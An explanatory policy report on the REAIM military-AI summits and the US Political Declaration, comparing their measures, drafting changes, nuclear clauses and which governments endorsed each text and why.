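# The REAIM Summits and the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI

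## What the summits and the Political Declaration are

REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, is a series of international summits about how armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). The Netherlands and South Korea started the series in The Hague in February 2023. Seoul hosted the second summit in September 2024, and the Spanish city of A Coruña hosted the third in February 2026. Each summit ended with a document that governments could endorse. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a separate text, and neither it nor the summits have produced a treaty. The United States launched the declaration at the first summit, revised it in November 2023 and later held its own meeting for the states that supported it.

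### The basic terms

Military AI capabilities include much more than weapons. Before the first meeting on the Political Declaration, a State Department official told the defence news site Breaking Defense that the agenda would cover every military application of AI, including unmanned weapons, battle networks, chatbots, and back-office software for logistics, maintenance and personnel.

Decision-support systems analyse data and recommend an action to a person, who then decides. Some recommend targets. Breaking Defense mentions the American Project Maven and the Israeli system Gospel, which both help intelligence staff designate targets for lethal strikes. An autonomous weapon system, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This is a working definition. Governments were still seeking an agreed one in December 2025, when Dutch ministers described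 the state of the talks in *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2025), the Dutch lower house's file on international security.

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from lawful targets, to refrain from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm relative to the expected military advantage, and to take precautions to spare civilians. These duties apply whatever tool a force uses, and AI could make them easier or harder to meet. US officials argue that better data analysis will reduce mistaken attacks, but a poorly tested system could label civilians as lawful targets. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law, describes both the promised gains and this risk.

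A government that endorses one of these texts declares political support for it but takes on no legal duty. A treaty, by contrast, binds the states that join it, and a state that breaks it breaks international law. Endorsers are still bound by existing law. A state that deliberately attacks civilians violates humanitarian law whether or not it has endorsed the Political Declaration. An endorser that skips the careful testing the Declaration recommends breaks a political commitment, but usually not international law.

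### Why the Netherlands wanted a wider forum

A narrow UN forum on military AI already existed. In 2016 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 128-member treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, set up a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons. The group works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision. By 2023 its members had not agreed on a definition of these weapons or on whether to write a binding text, although a clear majority wanted one.

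The Dutch initiative grew out of a parliamentary motion that did not mention AI. In April 2019 the legislators Koopmans, Van Helvert and colleagues (2019), in *Motie van het lid Koopmans c.s*, called on their government to press for a treaty or other binding rules on new weapons that might kill on a massive scale. The foreign minister, Ben Knapen, turned the motion into a plan for a conference on military AI in a letter of October 2021 in the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2021). He hoped for a step towards international agreements that would build on existing law.

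By July 2022 the plan had a clearer scope. The foreign and defence ministers told the Tweede Kamer that the conference would cover the use of force and the preparation and decisions that lead up to it, including data analysis and decision support as well as weapons. They also ruled out taking decisions on autonomous weapons outside the UN convention. After the first summit they told the Tweede Kamer again that REAIM was broader than the expert group's mandate and was not an alternative venue for formal talks on that group's subject.

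The Dutch government invited companies and researchers because most AI development happens in the civilian sector, and a conversation among governments alone would leave out the people who build the systems. Ministers gave the Tweede Kamer this reason in January 2023, and Knapen had given it in 2021. Besides restraint, the motives in Knapen's letter included keeping the country's technological edge and ensuring a level playing field for Dutch firms.

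In *Vragen van het lid Hammelburg (D66) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2023), a written exchange with the ministers Hoekstra and Ollongren, the Dutch legislator Hammelburg asked why the government had not sought a political commitment to ban fully autonomous weapons. The ministers replied that they had chosen a broad and inclusive approach, meant to contribute to stronger regulation in time. They added that few states would negotiate a ban outside the UN convention, and that a treaty made elsewhere without the major military powers, all of which belong to the convention, might achieve little. This is a reasonable answer about autonomous weapons, but four years after the Dutch parliament asked for binding rules, it had only a conference and a non-binding text.

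### From The Hague to Nairobi

The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised the first summit, held on 15 and 16 February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. About 2,000 people from more than 100 countries took part, including 80 national delegations. The organisers did not invite Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026).

The programme looked more like a large professional conference than a negotiation. There were more than 45 parallel sessions, most of them run by outside organisations, on subjects from drone swarms to AI in nuclear command and control. Companies and research institutes demonstrated systems in an exhibition area, universities held an academic forum, and a fictional film scenario linked the plenary debates. Governments endorsed the outcome document, the Call to Action, which also invited companies, academics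 and civil society to contribute to later discussions (REAIM, 2023).

South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. The Japan Times (2024) reported that 96 countries took part. The summit produced the Blueprint for Action.

No summit took place in 2025. In *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit*, a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, Harjani (2026) attributes the gap to an inadvertent delay that broke an annual rhythm and weakened the process's momentum. The summits had never really been annual, since nearly nineteen months separated The Hague from Seoul and just under seventeen separated Seoul from A Coruña. But the year without a summit did add to doubts about whether the series would continue.

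The third summit met in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. Spain's foreign and defence ministries organised it in coordination with the previous hosts, the Netherlands and South Korea. The Dutch government calls this arrangement a "troika". Governments held regional consultations beforehand in Geneva, Islamabad and Nairobi. In their agreement on running the event (Boletín Oficial del Estado, *Resolución de 22 de enero de 2026, de la Secretaría General Técnica*, 2026), the foreign ministry and the city called REAIM an incubator of ideas that could prepare the ground for later negotiations in the UN General Assembly.

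Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* describes a mix of public and closed meetings. The first day had plenary and parallel sessions on the technology, its military applications and its governance. The second day had a ministerial segment for the outcome document, the Pathways to Action, while non-government participants had separate sessions.

Attendance at the three summits is hard to compare. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (2026) reports more than 1,500 registered participants and more than 80 delegations at A Coruña. Those delegations include international organisations, whereas the Dutch figure of 80 for The Hague covers only countries. Spain had invited ministers from 160 countries, so turnout was around half.

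Kenya will host the fourth summit in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027, the first to be held in Africa. Its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, announced the summit on 19 June 2026 at a UN-linked conference in Geneva, after some observers had expected A Coruña to be the last. According to *Kenya to Host Global Military AI Summit in 2027* (2026), from Kenya's Ministry of Defence, the intended focus is turning commitments into practice through stronger institutions and trained staff. Kenya previously co-hosted the Seoul summit and held African regional meetings in 2024 and 2025.

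### The Global Commission

At the first summit, the Dutch government also announced an expert body, the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. Its first brief was broad. The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023) mentions raising awareness and clarifying how to define military AI, and ministers soon told parliament they expected strategic advice on frameworks and regulation. They wanted members from politics, universities, business and civil society in different regions, supported by a group of academic experts.

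The commission's members are independent, but it is a Dutch initiative. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a think tank, runs its secretariat at the Dutch foreign ministry's request. The commissioners held their fifth and last meeting in The Hague in June 2025 (HCSS, *Fifth GC REAIM Meeting The Hague during the 2025 NATO Summit*, 2025). They published their report, *Responsible by Design*, with recommendations for states, armed forces and the AI industry, on 23 September 2025. The Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, presented it to the UN General Assembly, and five commissioners presented it again in A Coruña.

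### The Political Declaration

Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, launched the Political Declaration in The Hague on 16 February 2023, the second day of the first summit. In his closing speech, the Dutch foreign minister, Hoekstra (2023), thanked the United States for having already responded to the Call to Action, though the two documents came out on the same day. The Declaration drew on the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020 and on similar principles from NATO. In written answers to Breaking Defense that March, the US State Department (2023) described the Declaration as non-binding guidelines on best practice for all military uses of AI, not only weapons.

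For its first eight months, the Declaration had no announced supporters besides its sponsor. On 1 November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris, in Britain for an international summit on AI safety, announced a first group of about thirty endorsing states. The State Department published a revised text the same month, and the list had grown to 47 by the time Vergun reported on it for the Pentagon's news service in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. The original "February text" and the revised "November text" differ enough that it matters which one a commentator means.

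The endorsing states held their first plenary on 19 and 20 March 2024 at the University of Maryland, just outside Washington. Harjani mistakenly dates the meeting to November 2024. The March dates appear in *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* (2024), an account by the university, which co-hosted the meeting, and in *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin. The news article that Harjani links to for the working groups also dates from March.

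That article, Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024), is the fullest public account of a closed-door meeting. Of the 60 countries present, 46 had endorsed the Declaration and 14 came as observers. Pentagon staff demonstrated an online toolkit for checking AI projects against ethical principles. Unintended bias came up repeatedly, because skewed data could lead a system to mistake a civilian for a fighter.

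The participants divided the follow-up work among three groups:

- **Assurance**, under the United States and Bahrain, took the technical questions: giving each system a well-defined use, testing it rigorously, and building in safeguards such as a means of shutting it off.
- **Accountability**, under Canada and Portugal, dealt with the people around the system. They need training in what it can and cannot do, and documentation that others can audit.
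- **Oversight**, under Austria alone, covered supervision by senior officials, measures against bias, and legal reviews, in which a state checks before using a weapon that it can do so lawfully.

The Political Declaration process ran alongside REAIM and involved many of the same countries. Mallory Stewart, then the assistant secretary of state in charge, argued that governments needed a place to discuss practical difficulties with one another. Summits that include activists and other non-government groups serve another purpose. Her argument has some merit, since a defence ministry will probably admit to weak testing more readily in a closed room. But outsiders can see very little of what the working groups did. The US government had wanted the plenary to become an annual event with a different host each year, but the process stopped in 2025 before a second one was held.

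The two efforts and the Global Commission have left six main documents, none of them legally binding.

| Document | Date | Sponsor | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action | 16 February 2023 | Netherlands, with South Korea | Summit statement open to endorsement |
| Political Declaration, February text | 16 February 2023 | United States | Guidelines, at first without other endorsers |
| Political Declaration, November text | November 2023 | United States | Revised guidelines with a list of endorsing states |
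| Blueprint for Action | 10 September 2024 | South Korea, with four co-hosts | Summit statement open to endorsement |
| *Responsible by Design* | 23 September 2025 | Global Commission, on Dutch initiative | Expert report with recommendations |
| Pathways to Action | 5 February 2026 | Spain, with the Netherlands and South Korea | Summit statement open to endorsement |

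## What the documents ask a state to do

Most of the November text of the Political Declaration is a list of things for states to do, with ten measures, A to J, followed by six commitments. The best guide to its wording is a paragraph-by-paragraph commentary, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023). Shawn Steene, a Pentagon policy adviser, helped develop the text, but Chris Jenks, a law professor who also advises the US Army's chief lawyer, did not. They wrote partly to promote the Declaration, so their commentary is better evidence of what the drafters meant than of whether the drafters were right.

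### The ten measures and six commitments

A state that endorses the November text should:

- (A) have its military organisations adopt and implement the Declaration's principles;
- (B) take appropriate steps, such as legal reviews, to keep its use of AI within international law, and consider how AI could help to protect civilians;
- (C) have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems, including weapons;
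- (D) take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias;
- (E) ensure that relevant personnel exercise appropriate care;
- (F) develop systems with methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation that its own relevant defence personnel can understand and audit;
- (G) train the people who use a system, or approve its use, to understand its limits and to guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny;
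- (H) give each system an explicit, well-defined use and engineer it for that use;
- (I) test safety, security and effectiveness rigorously throughout a system's life, and check that a system which keeps learning has not lost critical safety features;
- (J) put safeguards against failure in place, such as a way to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The measures clearly cover decision-support systems, because the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023, AGORA database copy) includes "generating recommendations" in its definition of what AI does.

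Some measures depend on others. An army cannot know what to test a system for (I) until it has settled what the system is for (H). Steene and Jenks also point out that paragraph C covers development and deployment but not use. Paragraphs B, E and G cover the conduct of the people who operate a system.

The six commitments are worded with "will", while the measures use "should". Endorsers will implement the measures, make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about implementation. They will also support other efforts towards responsible and lawful use, keep talking to one another, refine the measures or add new ones, and promote them to the rest of the world without prejudice to talks in other forums.

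### "Appropriate", "relevant" and "unintended"

Six of the ten measures contain the word "appropriate" or "appropriately". Steene and Jenks defend it as a way of matching effort to risk, with more rigorous testing and stronger safeguards for systems whose failure would have worse consequences. This makes sense for a text that covers both payroll and missiles, since a single standard would be too strict for payroll or too loose for missiles. But each government decides for itself what is appropriate, and the Declaration sets no minimum for any class of system.

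The word "relevant" limits which people paragraphs E and F cover. In paragraph E, it reflects that different staff develop, deploy and use a given system. The limit has a greater effect in paragraph F, because only a state's own relevant defence personnel need to be able to audit the system. The commentary states explicitly that F does not require a state to open its methods or data to anyone outside its defence establishment, so the paragraph gives no access to a parliament, a court or an allied government.

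Paragraph D uses the word "unintended" because armies want some biases. Steene and Jenks give the example of software that screens candidates for promotion, which an army might deliberately set to favour air-defence officers or people with language skills. They add that the drafters chose "minimise" because nobody could eliminate unintended bias. On a literal reading, D does not cover a bias that a government intends, however objectionable. Paragraph B might cover such a bias if it led to a breach of international law.

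### From the February text to the November text

The February text had twelve practices, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists in full. The drafters cut the one on nuclear weapons and moved the one on continued discussions into the six commitments. The other ten became measures A to J, most with new wording.

| Subject | February text | November text |
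|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Human control and involvement | No mention |
| Military principles | "Adopt, publish, and implement" | "Adopt and implement" |
| Legal compliance | "Effective steps" | "Appropriate steps" |
| Senior oversight | "All" high-consequence capabilities | "All" dropped; "effectively and appropriately" added |
| Care by personnel | Includes "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Phrase dropped |
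| Audit | Auditable, with no auditor specified | Auditable by the state's relevant defence personnel |
| Shutdown | An ability to design into systems | An example of an appropriate safeguard |
| Exports | A subject for endorsers' discussions | No mention |

The opening paragraph changed too. In the February version from the U.S. Department of State (2023), states should apply the measures "across the life cycle" of a system. In November this became "at relevant stages throughout the life cycle", which lets a state decide that some stages are not relevant.

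Most of these edits give governments more discretion, but a few make the text more demanding. The November text added automation bias to the training measure and civilian protection to the legal one. It also extended the safeguards from "serious failures" to failures in general. The February opening required AI use in armed conflict to accord with humanitarian law, while the November opening requires all military use of AI to comply with applicable international law.

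The removal of "publish" matters most to outsiders, because a state can now adopt principles internally and release only the information it considers appropriate. Washington most likely loosened the wording to attract co-signatories, since governments sign more readily when a text leaves more to their discretion.

### What the summit documents added

The REAIM (2023) Call to Action is much vaguer than either version of the Declaration. The first 16 of its 25 paragraphs mainly record shared views, and only the last nine make up the call itself. Its endorsers say they will work to keep humans responsible and accountable for decisions. They also acknowledge that an army may fall behind if it adopts AI too slowly but may cause inadvertent harm if it adopts AI before enough testing. The most concrete request to governments, in paragraph 19, is to develop national frameworks, strategies and principles.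 Neither "weapon" nor "legal review" appears in the text.

The REAIM (2024) Blueprint for Action has three parts, covering international peace and security, implementation, and future governance. Paragraph 4 lists five uses that deserve particular attention: AI-enabled weapons, decision support for combat operations, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. This list gives a ministry some idea of where to begin, which the Call to Action did not. Paragraph 9 adds that responsibility can never pass to machines, and that personnel should be able to understand, explain and trace a system's outputs.

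The Blueprint's commitments are weaker than its topics suggest. In paragraph 10, endorsers commit to further discuss measures such as testing protocols and oversight, not to adopt them. Paragraph 11 only encourages effective legal review procedures. Harjani's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (RSIS, 2025) welcomes the attention to legal review and data governance but criticises the lack of guidance on implementation.

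The Blueprint is arguably weaker on data than the earlier Call to Action. Its paragraph 17 acknowledges a need for "further discussions" on rules for collecting, storing, processing, exchanging and deleting data. Under paragraph 10 of the Call to Action, states should establish such governance from the early design phase.

The REAIM Pathways to Action contains far more practical detail. Paragraph 18 calls for audit trails and documentation throughout a system's life, and for mechanisms to report incidents and learn from them. Paragraph 21 encourages governments to appoint a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer, to coordinate between departments and with other countries. Other paragraphs cover risk assessments before deployment, protection against data poisoning, and investigations after an operation.

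Paragraph 23 covers confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce the risk that one state misreads another. Governments could share their policies and legal review methods, hold joint table-top exercises, arrange visits to research centres, and consider crisis-communication channels.

Paragraph 11 of the Pathways also mentions artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that could match people across most intellectual work, and artificial superintelligence, which would surpass them. It gives both as examples of advances that might outpace methods for checking that systems are safe. The document sets out no specific measure for either.

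### The clause on nuclear weapons

A commitment that has been added to and dropped from these texts over time asks states to maintain "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. Because it includes the word "informing", it can cover the warnings and analysis that leaders rely on as well as the launch order.

*Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) traces the wording to a working paper that France, Britain and the United States submitted to a nuclear non-proliferation conference in 2022. The United States put the same language in the February text, but it appears in none of the ten measures or six commitments of November. According to Su and colleagues, US consultations with allies had suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion".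 *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, urged the United States to keep seeking consensus on it.

The clause returned in paragraph 5 of the Seoul Blueprint, with an added reference to the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons. Four nuclear-armed states endorsed the Blueprint: France, Pakistan, Britain and the United States. Two months later, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their wording was narrower because it left out the steps that inform the decision. The later Pathways to Action again omits the clause and does not contain the word "nuclear".

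In RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), Harjani and Liu argue that the omission is unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. They cite a December 2025 UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command and control, which every nuclear-armed state either opposed or abstained on.

That explains why states would resist a binding rule better than it explains why the sentence is missing. Three nuclear powers had volunteered the wording in 2022, and four accepted it in Seoul in a non-binding document. A full explanation would have to include what changed between September 2024 and February 2026. The UN vote may be a sign that positions were hardening, but states can oppose a resolution for many reasons.

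### What the Global Commission recommended

In GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), the Global Commission made five core recommendations. Harjani and Liu find two of them in the Pathways: grounding military AI in ethics and international law, and adopting national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life. They list three that states left out:

- a legally binding agreement that humans will keep control of the decision to authorise nuclear weapons;
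- a permanent dialogue among governments, industry and civil society, for which a yearly REAIM meeting could be the starting point;
- a central network of experts to help states build knowledge and capacity.

The commission's nuclear recommendation calls for agreement "at a legally binding level", but its explanation also allows for national policy declarations, which governments can usually withdraw at will. Even so, the UN's disarmament chief, Nakamitsu (2025), in *Remarks at Launch of the First Report of the Global Commission*, took particular note of the call for a binding instrument and especially welcomed the permanent dialogue.

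Harjani and Liu suggest cost as the obstacle to the dialogue and the expert network, since states are wary of paying for new multilateral bodies. The network is still partly present in paragraph 24 of the Pathways, which promotes regional centres of excellence, knowledge-sharing hubs and directories of contacts. These could do some of the same work without the central hub that the commission wanted.

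### An invented example: software that proposes targets

Suppose an army wants software that combines drone video with intercepted communications and proposes targets. Two analysts divide the proposals between them, and a commander decides whether to strike. The army's government has endorsed both the November text and the Pathways to Action.

Under paragraph H, the army first defines the use as finding military vehicles in open country. If a commander later wants the software to pick out individuals in a city, that is a new use, and the earlier tests provide little evidence of how well the software will do it. Paragraph 15 of the Pathways likewise ties a system to the uses the army has tested it for.

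Paragraph B and paragraph 16 of the Pathways both cover legal review. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already obliges its parties to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful. Software that only recommends targets does not fit neatly into any of these categories. Harjani notes that AI is harder to define for such a review than a missile, and that few countries have the capacity to review new weapons at all. Paragraph B avoids the classification problem by covering every military AI capability, but it mentions legal review only as an example of an appropriate step. Steene and Jenks say that training in the law of armed conflict can also be an appropriate step, so an army might argue that its training was enough.

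Paragraph C requires senior officials to oversee the project if its consequences could be serious, as they could here. The commentary offers an American procedure as a model, in which senior officials review autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A person decides on each strike, so this software is not an autonomous weapon and the army would have to choose to apply the procedure.

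Paragraph I and paragraph 15 of the Pathways both apply to testing, but neither sets an acceptable error rate. If one proposal in twenty turned out to be a civilian vehicle, the analysts would have to catch ten mistakes a day at 200 daily proposals and fifty at 1,000. The army should also measure whether the software reduces civilian harm at all, because GC REAIM found little empirical evidence that using AI to identify targets does so.

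The analysts and the commander then need training under paragraph G and paragraph 13 of the Pathways, which adds a familiarisation phase before operational use. Besides automation bias, GC REAIM describes how an early machine estimate of casualties can skew a commander's later judgement even after new data contradicts it, and how people who rely on software for long enough may lose the ability to make the assessment themselves.

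Paragraph J calls for safeguards such as a means of shutting the software down if it behaves in unintended ways. Shutting down a system like this one would not withdraw any proposals still in the analysts' queue or on the commander's desk, so the army also needs a way to recall them.

Records fall under paragraph F, which deals with how developers built the system. It does not expressly require a log of each proposal and what the analyst did with it. Paragraph 18 of the Pathways comes closer, since it covers incident reports and audit trails across the whole life cycle.

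Publication is the last and least demanding step. Under the second commitment, the government releases "appropriate information" about implementation, and under paragraph 23 of the Pathways it may share its policies and review methods where national security allows. Neither provision requires it to disclose that the software exists or what its error rate is.

The army could complete all these steps and still give its analysts very little time for each target. Two analysts working eight-hour shifts without breaks have 960 minutes a day between them. That allows 4.8 minutes per target with 200 proposals, or about 58 seconds with 1,000. If both analysts had to examine every target, these times would halve.

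The documents touch on this problem but do not settle it. Paragraph 12 of the Call to Action mentions human limits of time and capacity, and paragraph 12 of the Pathways lists fatigue among the factors that should shape human involvement. None of the texts sets a minimum time per target or a maximum number of targets per analyst. A universal figure would make little sense, since an analyst might recognise a column of tanks in seconds but need hours to assess an apartment block. The documents could instead have asked each state to set and record its own limit before deployment.

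## Who has endorsed, who has not, and why

A government endorses one of these documents by telling the sponsor that it supports the text, and the sponsor adds the government to a public list. Parliaments don't have to ratify the endorsement. In the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (2023), the listed countries "underline the need" to put responsible use higher on the political agenda and to promote initiatives that support it. Endorsing the Political Declaration is a stronger commitment, because the state also promises to carry out its measures.

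The lists of endorsing countries stay open after a summit ends, so any count needs a date. Courthouse News reported that twenty of the attending countries had not signed the Call to Action when the meeting in The Hague closed. The list for A Coruña, on the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs page *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), begins with "As of today".

### The counts

The Political Declaration had 32 endorsers on 1 November 2023, according to Steene and Jenks, and 47 later that month. Akin gives a total of 54 by the March 2024 plenary. In October 2024 a senior Pentagon official put the number at almost 60, and DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on ‘responsible AI’* (2024) lists Ukraine, Panama, Ethiopia, Israel and New Zealand among the recent additions. The last firm figure is 58 at the end of December 2024, from Palayer and Bruun's *Artificial intelligence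 and international peace and security* (2025), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. Work on the Declaration stopped soon afterwards, so 58 is probably the final number unless the United States revives it.

Sources differ on how many countries endorsed the Call to Action. DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) gives 60, and Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* gives more than 60. RSIS wrote "more than 50" in February 2026, and Harjani, who links to the official Dutch list, wrote "nearly 60" that July. Harjani's figure is the safest to use. The Dutch list covers "countries and territories", so a count of its entries could exceed a count of states, which may explain part of the difference.

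The number of states endorsing the Blueprint was still unclear on the closing day, Lee reported for Reuters in *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in the military*. Two days later, *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gave the number as 61. Palayer and Bruun give 63, so a couple of states probably joined late.

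The Pathways to Action started with much less support than the Blueprint. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, counted 35 endorsers among the 85 countries attending on 5 February 2026, or 41 per cent, compared with 64 per cent in Seoul (61 of 96). The total rose to 40 by 26 February and 45 by July. That gain of ten seems to be larger than the Blueprint's gain after its summit, but the Blueprint still has more endorsers, with 63.

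### Where ten governments stand

The table below shows the positions of ten governments. The Pathways column follows the Spanish list as of July 2026. The Political Declaration column is based mainly on the endorsers that the U.S. State Department (2023) announced in November 2023, and eleven more states joined later. "Reportedly no" is based on WebJosh, a site that reposts news, so the evidence is weak. Resolving any "unclear" entry would require the sponsor's own list.

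| Government | Call to Action | Political Declaration, November text | Blueprint for Action | Pathways to Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes, as sponsor | Yes | No |
| China | Yes | Not by November 2023 | No | No |
| Russia | Not invited | Not by November 2023 | Not invited | Not invited |
| India | Reportedly no | Not by November 2023 | No | No |
| Israel | No | Yes, by October 2024 | No | No |
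| Brazil | Reportedly no | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| South Africa | Reportedly no | Not by November 2023 | Unclear | No |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pakistan | Unclear | Not by November 2023 | Yes | Yes |

Two entries contradict news reports. Waldersee wrote for Reuters in 2026 that around 60 nations, "excluding China", had endorsed a "blueprint for action" at the two earlier summits. China did not endorse the Seoul document, but it did endorse the one from The Hague. Reuters itself named China among the signatories in February 2023, as did Courthouse News, and RSIS agrees. Waldersee seems to have merged the two documents. The Japan Times listed Russia among the participants that refused to back the Blueprint, but Russia was not there because the organisers had not invited it, as both Palayer and Bruun and GZERO Media's *China's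 nuclear noncommitment* (2024) confirm.

The Spanish list includes 24 of NATO's 32 members, all but the United States, Poland, Slovakia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro and North Macedonia. Slovakia, Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro and North Macedonia had all endorsed a similar text, the Political Declaration, in November 2023. Neither Waldersee nor RSIS names any of the seven European absentees when explaining the low total, and a missing name could mean a refusal, an administrative delay or something in between.

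### What the absent governments have said

Chinese officials have consistently preferred to work through the UN. Reuters reported that China recommended that route at the first summit. At A Coruña, the head of its delegation, Li Chijiang, again called for the UN to play its role and for standards based on broad consensus. Li also said that weapon systems must always remain under human control. *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, on the website Geopolitechs, reproduces the foreign ministry's account of the speech, which contains no specific objection to the Pathways.

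The objections that commentators usually attribute to Beijing come from Jin Liang, a reporter for the Beijing Daily, whose analysis appears on the same page. Jin argues that China distrusts vague terms such as "responsible use" and sees nothing in the text to offset the lead of countries that developed the technology first. Jin also says that China fears the framework would entrench Western dominance, and that it wants room to develop its own systems while it catches up. These claims are a journalist's inference and should be cited that way, although Jin may know how officials think.

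The complaint about vagueness doesn't fit China's record well, because the only one of the four documents China endorsed, the Call to Action, is also the vaguest. A wish to keep its options open would explain the pattern better. Just Security attributes China's refusal in Seoul more narrowly to the Blueprint's clause on human involvement in decisions about nuclear weapons. That can't fully explain why China didn't endorse the Pathways in 2026, because the Pathways has no such clause.

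The nuclear clause had put off other governments for the opposite reason. Some states thought the version in the February text of the Political Declaration legitimised nuclear weapons and were reluctant to sign, according to Palayer and Bruun, and the United States then dropped it to broaden support. A sponsor that keeps the clause may lose a nuclear power, states that want nuclear weapons abolished, or both.

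At UN talks in Geneva in June 2026, Russia's delegation called REAIM "destructive" and accused a narrow group of countries of imposing ready-made solutions on others, Just Security reports. Russia has an obvious motive to say this because the organisers shut it out, but the list of endorsers gives the accusation some support. More than half of the 45 Pathways endorsers belong to NATO, while only four are African (Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal) and three are Latin American (Chile, Ecuador and Panama).

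The reasons the United States has given publicly concern military AI policy and the UN more than REAIM itself. The Trump administration opposed a UN resolution in October 2025, warning of a global regime with "centralized control" over the technology and American forces. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon called for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism". Just Security infers from such statements that the administration has no interest in building international norms, and the inference is well supported. The same outlet added in July that Washington had not rejected REAIM in the way it had rejected a UN role.

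Jin explains the American refusal differently, arguing that the United States wants to protect its lead and prefers to write rules with a small circle of allies. The first motive is plausible, but the second is hard to reconcile with this administration's suspension of the Political Declaration, which had brought together mostly friendly states under US leadership.

CENJOWS, an Indian defence think tank, describes India's approach to the Seoul summit as "wait and watch". The Government of India's *UNSG Submission*, sent to the UN secretary-general, calls for collective global efforts on AI governance and standards. India also co-sponsored the Geneva talks, where its ambassador said that human judgement must be preserved throughout a system's life, according to NDTV. These positions would be compatible with most of the Pathways, so they do not explain why India has not signed.

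Israel declined to endorse the Call to Action (Ynet, 2023) and the Blueprint, but it joined the Political Declaration. *Israel's input following UNGA resolution 79/239* asks for a professional, "non-politicized" discussion and warns against stigmatising AI. Its examples of practical measures, which Israel presents only as a selection, closely follow the Declaration on legal review, care by personnel and senior oversight, but omit the measures on bias, auditing, training, testing and shutdown. The submission does not explain why Israel accepted the American text but not the summit ones. Israel may have preferred the Declaration's closed meetings of governments to summits that activists also attend, but this is a guess.

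### Why support fell in A Coruña

Several delegates and other attendees told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions concern over a possible American annexation of Greenland and disputes about Ukraine and the regulation of technology companies. These accounts credibly describe the mood, but the delegates were anonymous, the hesitant countries were unnamed, and 24 of America's 31 NATO allies had endorsed by July.

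Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament research institute who advised on the process, offered another explanation, that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document. The Pathways contains more practical detail than its predecessors, which is consistent with her explanation. If she is right, the organisers face an awkward choice before Nairobi between including detail that defence ministries can use and making the text easier for governments to endorse.

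Some observers blame the newer UN track for drawing states away from REAIM. RSIS calls this misleading, because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsor both efforts. Their sponsorship shows that they see no rivalry, but other governments may not agree, and a state like China or India can say it prefers to work through the UN.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Waldersee that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible restrictions but do not want to limit themselves when their adversaries may not. The term comes from game theory. Suppose two rival states each choose between restraint and racing ahead, and each ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The first number in each cell is state A's rank and the second is state B's.

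| | B shows restraint | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows restraint** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whether B shows restraint (4 against 3) or races (2 against 1). The same holds for B, so both race and get 2 each, although mutual restraint would have given them 3 each.

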